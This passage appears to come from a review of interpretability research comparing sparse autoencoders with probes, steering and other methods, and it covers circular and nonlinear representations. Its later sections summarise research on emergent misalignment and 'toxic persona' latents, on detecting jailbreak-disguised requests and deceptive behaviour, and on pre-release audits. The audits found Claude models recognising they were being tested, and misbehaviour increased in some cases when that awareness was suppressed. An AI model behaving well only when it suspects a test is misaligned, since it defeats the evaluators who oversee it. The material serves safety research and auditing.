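A direction can pass the tests described so far and still be no more useful in practice than a simpler method. Training a sparse autoencoder can take hundreds of millions of activations, whereas a linear probe needs only some labelled examples, and a difference of means only subtracts one average activation from another. Comparing these methods measures behavioural utility. It also gives indirect evidence about the dictionary, which should make some task easier if it lists the concepts the model uses.

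### Probes built from latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collects 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test prediction, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. All the classifiers use Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text. The baselines, logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, are fitted directly to this activation. The SAE probe encodes the activation with a Gemma Scope autoencoder, keeps the k latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average coefficients differ most between the two classes, and fits a logistic regression to those.

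If a task depends on a few concepts and each has its own latent, the SAE probe has 16 relevant numbers to weigh instead of several thousand that each mix several concepts, so it should be less likely to fit noise. Any advantage should be largest where ordinary probes struggle, so Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 1,024 down to 2, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50 per cent. In a fourth test, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

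If someone tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score, some probes will win by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and only then measured it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or unbalanced data, they chose SAE probes more often, but the average did not improve.

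Validation data is unreliable when labels are flipped or texts are shifted, so in those settings the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse on the eight shifted data sets. In one of these, the task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, where 0.5 is chance. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, although an automated description had labelled it "mentions of living rooms".

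Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 data sets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent before. They then gave the baseline access to the whole text as well:

score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(hₜ · q) × (hₜ · v)

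Here hₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is used to detect the property. Against this baseline, the SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly, with promising SAE results disappearing once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

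The study's result undermines the use of good probing scores as evidence for SAEs when a probe without a dictionary scores as well or better. The study can't show that the dictionaries lack the right concepts because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on the practical task of detecting requests for harmful help. Some of these requests were disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. The training set combined harmful and harmless requests with four jailbreaks. The new test set came from other sources and used two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also contained requests that only looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

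An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out requests of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the new ones. Single latents did much worse. About 20 latents together fit the training data and did well on similar requests, but they were less accurate on the new set, where the team had expected a sparse probe to do better. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

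Reconstruction error is part of the explanation. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on the new ones. The error term e therefore contained information that helped the probe generalise, and no choice of latents could recover it. Smith and colleagues add that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary would have given disappointing results here.

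The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them as a tool for exploration. They wrote that their own probing result would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. However, Smith and colleagues also cite a separate study by Apollo Research, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

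### Steering against prompts and averages

The obvious alternative to controlling a model by adding a direction is to prompt it for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches with each other and with fine-tuning, and tested several ways of finding a direction. It used 500 concept descriptions from Gemma Scope's lists for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each supervised method received up to 144 generated examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. At the price reported in the paper, the examples for one concept cost less than one cent.

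The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, uses

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

both to detect the concept, through an inner product, and to steer, by adding a multiple of v. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that expresses the concept perfectly in fluent prose but ignores the instruction scores 0. This matters because strong steering often makes a model talk about the concept whatever the user asked.

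Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means and related methods were best for detection. SAEs were not competitive on either task, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. A new supervised method, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering, came close to the best methods on both.

The comparison tests a latent together with its label. If a latent labelled "legal terms" actually responds to dates, using it to steer toward legal terms will fail even if its direction controls dates perfectly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore used supervision to select and label latents. On AxBench, their latents came close to LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning. They also found that low L0 may not be crucial for steering. Much of the original shortfall thus seems to come from choosing the wrong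 latents, but using supervision to fix this gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples.

CLaS-Bench, the test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a chosen language, produced a wider gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for difference-in-means on the activations and 42.3 for difference-in-means on SAE latents, on a scale that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. It is tempting to blame the dictionary for the 42 points. With the general equation, the difference between the average activations for two languages is

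h̄₁ − h̄₂ = D(z̄₁ − z̄₂) + (ē₁ − ē₂)

where the bars denote averages. If the SAE version keeps all the latents and works at the same layer, it leaves out only the last term. A large gap would then mean that much of the information about language was in the reconstruction error, unless the two vectors were scaled differently. But the best activation-based setting used layer 20 and the best SAE setting used layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result favours the first procedure as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of the dictionary.

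Individual neurons are another simple alternative. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore a weighted sum of directions, with no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by reading their descriptions, the passages that activate them and the words they promote. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also argue that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which challenges one of the original reasons for learning a dictionary.

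### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) combines eight tests so that researchers can compare dictionaries under the same conditions. Four measure how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions, how accurate its latent descriptions are, how much absorption occurs, and how well probing works with a few latents. The other four edit the model or a classifier to remove a misleading correlation, disable one class without affecting others, change one fact about a thing while keeping the rest, or remove hazardous knowledge.

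Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably improve results on the practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with the size of the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 on their own probing tasks. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The study also found that a larger L0, meaning less sparsity, produced better probes, while the width of the dictionary hardly mattered. Choosing a dictionary for its sparsity may therefore make prediction worse.

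SAEBench compares dictionaries with each other, so a high score doesn't mean that a dictionary beats methods that don't use one. A high score also doesn't mean that training found the right directions, since Korznikov and colleagues got similar probing and editing scores from partly random autoencoders.

Averaging description quality over latents can also mislead, because rarely active latents count as much as frequently active ones. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the activations have 3,000 dimensions and a dictionary has 100,000 latents. Of these, 97,000 each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 3,000 reconstruct all the activations but have no meaning of their own. About 97 per cent of the latents would have excellent descriptions, yet almost all the activity on an ordinary text would come from the rest. They recommend also reporting an average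 that weights each latent by how often it is active.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Most of these comparisons start with a concept the researcher can already name, so they can also collect examples of it for a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that this explains the pattern of results, since the failures came from using sparse autoencoders to act on known concepts and the successes from using them to find concepts nobody had specified.

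Their best evidence comes from analyzing text collections. HypotheSAEs, a method developed by some of the same researchers, trains an autoencoder on text embeddings and picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then turns these latents into hypotheses in plain words. On real data, the method yielded about twice as many statistically significant findings as methods that ask a language model to propose hypotheses directly, and it used a tenth or less of the compute. This is a real advantage over a baseline, but it concerns patterns in the texts and would hold even if the embedding model didn't use the latents in its own computation.

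Smith and colleagues had a similar success while preparing their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Every harmful request was an instruction. The team doubts it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. The discovery also improved the linear probes, because the team removed such differences before training them.

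Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw in a data set of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that mainly responds to full stops could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran the ordinary logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The simple method could therefore have revealed the flaw, although they tried it only when they already knew from the latent what to look for. They also suggest that latents may have an advantage, because a dictionary can separate several independent patterns that a classifier combines into one direction.

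Another latent appeared to find labelling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. To be right about a mislabelled sentence, a classifier must contradict its label, which is easier if it has learned the labels less well. Logistic regression also found many of the same errors.

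The results therefore fit the distinction that Peng, Movva and colleagues draw, but methods for discovery should also be compared with simpler baselines. In an exercise at Anthropic, investigators looked for an objective that colleagues had deliberately hidden in a model, and searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

### Persona latents in misaligned models

Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause in a version of GPT-4o, a model then in wide use, by comparing the activity of SAE latents before and after such training.

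Several of the latents that had become more active corresponded to what the team calls misaligned personas. The most important one, the "toxic persona" latent, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made them less common. Its activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

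The interventions show that the direction affects the behaviour, but not that the narrow training worked mainly through it. The hypothesis came from the dictionary, since nobody had asked in advance whether the model was imitating a type of character.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) provide partial support from outside OpenAI. They took a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, without using a sparse dictionary. They then used it to suppress misaligned answers in versions trained on other data. This supports the claim that a single direction can control much of the behaviour, but it does not test whether that direction represents a persona. It also shows that a simple difference between activations can be enough once one knows which behaviour to look for.

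### Audits before release

Safety tests of a new model are much less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. This was a concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote during Anthropic's tests that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic compared SAE latents between earlier and later stages of training, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with its release in 2025. Latents for fake or suspicious content were among those that had become more active on the test scenarios.

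To check whether such representations influenced behaviour, the auditors suppressed them and repeated the tests, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the case as an example of a simple method succeeding, because the difference between the activations on one pair of prompts was enough to find a direction that worked, without a dictionary. The auditors used the dictionary to help show what had changed and a difference of activations to help test its effect, much as Peng, Movva and colleagues would recommend.

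For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used a method that replaces the weighted sum with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The two copies are trained together, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. An auditor can read the description directly instead of interpreting a list of latents.

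During the audit before the model's release, the descriptions helped explain some safety-relevant behaviours. They also revealed cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it was aware of being tested, though it never said so in its output. Because the training objective does not reward faithfulness, the researchers checked their case studies with methods such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks were independent of the descriptions, but the same team carried them out.

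A stronger test used a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They therefore knew the right answer, which is not known for the behaviour of a commercial model. Automated investigators with the descriptions did better than those with baseline tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap ran a similar test of neurons on open models trained to have hidden behaviours, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover those behaviours.

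### Changes in the laboratories' priorities

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards safety problems on which it can measure progress. The team now chooses a problem first and then a method that suits it.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out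 their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the growing need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, for which it is important to know what the model represented when it acted.

Anthropic has not given up on dictionaries. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that they "don't speak for themselves" because their complex output still needs interpreting. A month later, participants in its fellowship programme presented a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, in *Circuits Updates* (2026), where they called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

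## Structure that single directions miss

Most of the decompositions so far give each concept one direction, but some of what networks represent doesn't fit this format. The best-studied cases are the days of the week and the months, which several language models arrange in a circle.

### Why a circle has no "next day" direction

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. With two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, the vector for the day at angle θ is

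cos θ · u + sin θ · v

Neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart on the circle, so the direction from one day to the next turns by 51.4 degrees with each step. The step from Thursday to Friday comes three steps after the one from Monday to Tuesday, so their directions differ by 154 degrees and have a cosine of −0.90.

Now treat the step from Monday to Tuesday as a "next day" direction and add it to Thursday. If Monday is at angle 0, the sum is

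(−0.90, 0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 1.22)

This point lies at 136 degrees, while Thursday is at 154 and Friday at 206, so the edit has moved Thursday back towards Wednesday. Averaging over many pairs, which helped with noisy word offsets, fails here because the seven steps from one day to the next form a closed heptagon and average to zero.

The circle is still linear in a broader sense. It lies in a two-dimensional subspace, a linear probe can pick out each day, and a single matrix maps each day to the next by rotating the plane 51.4 degrees. But neither u nor v stands for a concept. For example, the coefficient of u is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

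Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). A feature is reducible if a rotation can split it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Real data fit these definitions only approximately, so the team measures how close a feature comes to splitting.

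Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty favours covering a circle with many directions, each for a small part of it, because with only a few directions most points would need two. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so they grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the automatic measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

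### What the model does with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved almost none, although it has the circles too.

The team fitted a probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the one for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the circle passes the comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

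Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The evidence comes from patching between tasks. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63 per cent of the patches still revealed the correct sum, so some of the errors came only from converting the sum into a month.

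The addition relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. These neurons also work with circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, none of which is 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a position.

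The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed which day entered the calculation, while Feucht and colleagues traced what happened to it afterwards. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, the weekday circle supplies an input to the calculation but does not compute the answer.

### A ring or seven points

A circle also suggests that the points between two days have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's representation of Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. However, explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the clock times did.

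They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of equal length in a direction outside the circle's plane moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Uncertainty between two days doesn't put the activation at an angle between them either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle and hardly changed its angle.

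Steering around the circle at layer 2 also changed the output unevenly, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Steering at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, as an earlier study had found, but that layer is so close to the output that an edit there acts almost directly on the word scores. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They caution that the uneven effects come partly from the scores of the weekday names themselves, and that a concept without fixed values, such as colour, may behave differently.

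If they are right, the weekdays are less of a problem for sparse dictionaries than first appeared. Seven latents, one per day, could represent the seven points exactly, with only one active at a time. The list of latents would not show the order of the days, but the cosines between the latents' directions still would.

### Spirals and magnitudes

A spiral combines a circle with a line. One could represent the number n by the three coordinates

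(n/10, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

so that 4 and 14 have the same last digit on the circle and different positions along the line. Lee and colleagues list studies that report spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in three models, including Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. The spiral in the formula is curved but fits into three dimensions, so a small set of directions can still hold it.

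Codes based on magnitude are harder to explain as linear combinations of concepts. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies small recurrent networks trained to repeat up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest ones stored each symbol with the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of its contribution to the vector, an arrangement the team compares to the layers of an onion.

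This works roughly like the number 3.7, which stores the digits 3 and 7 on the same line at different scales. To read the 7, one must first find the 3 and subtract it, which no single inner product can do. The network's vector is still a weighted sum, but each direction identifies only a symbol, and the coefficient encodes the symbol's position.

To identify the code, Csordás and colleagues tried to exchange symbols in the stored vector. They assumed either a separate subspace for each position, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or the onion code. These edits produced the right sequence at the following rates:

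| Size of the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The search method probably didn't cause the linear edits to fail on the smallest networks, because it succeeded on control networks of the same size. The failure is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that networks represent concepts only as directions. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because the linear code appeared as soon as the networks were large enough to hold it.

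### When the wrong concept looks non-linear

A failed linear probe can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. In the board game *Othello*, two players place black and white discs and capture each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from the earlier ones. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

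Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes predicted a disc's colour poorly but were almost always right about whether it belonged to the player about to move. The worst colour probe was barely more accurate than always guessing each square's most likely state, while the best ownership probe was slightly more accurate than the best non-linear probe for colour.

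The reason is visible in a small table of cases. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if m and t are equal:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| My disc (m = 1) | black | white |
| Your disc (m = −1) | white | black |

The two black cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if the network stores m and t linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports similar accuracies, points out that "mine" and "yours" are the natural concepts for the task, since the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent.

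Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses these directions by adding them to the activations to change a disc's owner. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves, relative to the altered board, from 2.7 to 0.10. The earlier study's more complicated non-linear edit reduced it to 0.12. But the board does not explain everything the network does, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before its activations contain the full board.

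### Relations between things that occur together

The training data may also decide whether a relation is linear. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose study Lee and colleagues describe, tried to predict the representation of an object, such as a capital, from that of its subject, such as a country:

h_object = W h_subject + b

The matrix W makes the map much more flexible than a word analogy, which allows only a fixed offset b. W could even rotate the weekday circle. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps worked for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data, like countries and their capitals. They failed for relations whose pairs occur together less often, like companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations in a model that had learned both well.

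A model can therefore encode a relation that no such map captures. Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency causes this or is only correlated with it. In either case, a linear method that works on capitals, a common test case since word2vec, may fail on facts that appear less often in the training data.

### How a sparse dictionary cuts up a curve

Suppose a concept varies continuously around a circle, and an autoencoder covers the circle with evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. A point at an angle φ from the nearest direction then has a squared error of sin²φ, as a fraction of its squared length. The average error is 6.4 per cent with 7 latents, 1.7 per cent with 14 and 0.4 per cent with 28.

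This error is perpendicular to the active direction, and its sign and size give the exact position between one latent and the next, so it isn't random noise. Engels et al. (2025) call what autoencoders leave out their "dark matter", which in this example is information about a concept that the dictionary appears to cover. The error also complicates interventions that preserve it. If an experimenter moves the coefficient from one latent to its neighbour, the old error no longer fits, because it is perpendicular to the first latent's direction, not the neighbour's.

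Three directions 120 degrees apart would avoid the error. But as with "red", "triangle" and "velvet", a sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents a point in between than when its two neighbours are summed. Adding more, narrower latents to the dictionary therefore reduces the penalty.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies this splitting in general. A manifold here is a curved set of activations with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. An autoencoder captures a manifold if the same few latents reconstruct all of it, and shatters it if separate latents each cover a region. Dilution is an intermediate case in which many overlapping latents are active and no small group of them is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

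Five autoencoder designs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that they used far more latents to rebuild a manifold than it has dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, many latents were active on years with a particular final digit, while others followed the decade. Someone reading the latents' descriptions one by one would find "years ending in 7" and might never notice that the model arranges the years along a curve.

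Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Many ways of dividing a curve among latents work about equally well, so two training runs may produce different ones. Steering with a single latent may also push the activation off the curve. This explanation is plausible for continuous concepts, but less so for the seven weekdays, where the obvious best arrangement is one latent per day.

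### Groups and subspaces

One response is to keep the autoencoder and find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead, with a model from physics called the Ising model. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of activity is then proportional to

exp(the sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + the sum of aᵢsᵢ over all latents)

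The number aᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how directly latents i and j depend on each other. If two latents jointly span a manifold, they tend to be active together and J is positive. If they cover different regions of a manifold, the activity of one excludes that of the other and J is negative. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore a reason to put two latents in the same group.

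In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the groups. So did a simpler measure of how often latents are active together, but the cosine between directions did not. The weekday circle shows why, since Monday and Thursday belong to the same group but have a cosine of −0.90. Engels and colleagues could still find the days because their method links Monday to Thursday through the days in between. Applied to a whole dictionary, the couplings recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that contribute to several manifolds blur the pattern.

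The more thorough change is to replace the single directions in the general equation with subspaces:

h = b + V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + e

The columns of each matrix V span one subspace, and the short vector f gives the position within that subspace. If each matrix has only one column, this reduces to the original equation. Lamsiyah and colleagues list subspace and manifold methods among the newer designs, along with dictionaries that link specific latents to more general ones.

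One entry for "day of the week" can then replace a scattered set of latents while keeping the order of the days. It may also be more stable across layers. Engels and colleagues fitted one probe within the plane they had found by grouping latents in layer 8 of Mistral, and another directly to that layer's activations. The direct probe worked slightly better on layer 8. When they applied both probes to layer 6, the one based on latents still changed the answers strongly, while the direct probe had almost no effect.

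Explanations that use multidimensional subspaces are less simple. A latent has one number to interpret, whereas the axes of a plane are arbitrary, because rotating V and turning f back by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged. A person therefore has to discover that the angle represents the day. Someone also has to choose the number of dimensions. A single subspace as large as the whole space would reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, much like a dictionary with one direction per input. Fitting a smooth curve inside the subspace also assumes that the points between the observed values mean something, and Gupta and colleagues found no sign of this in the weekday circle.
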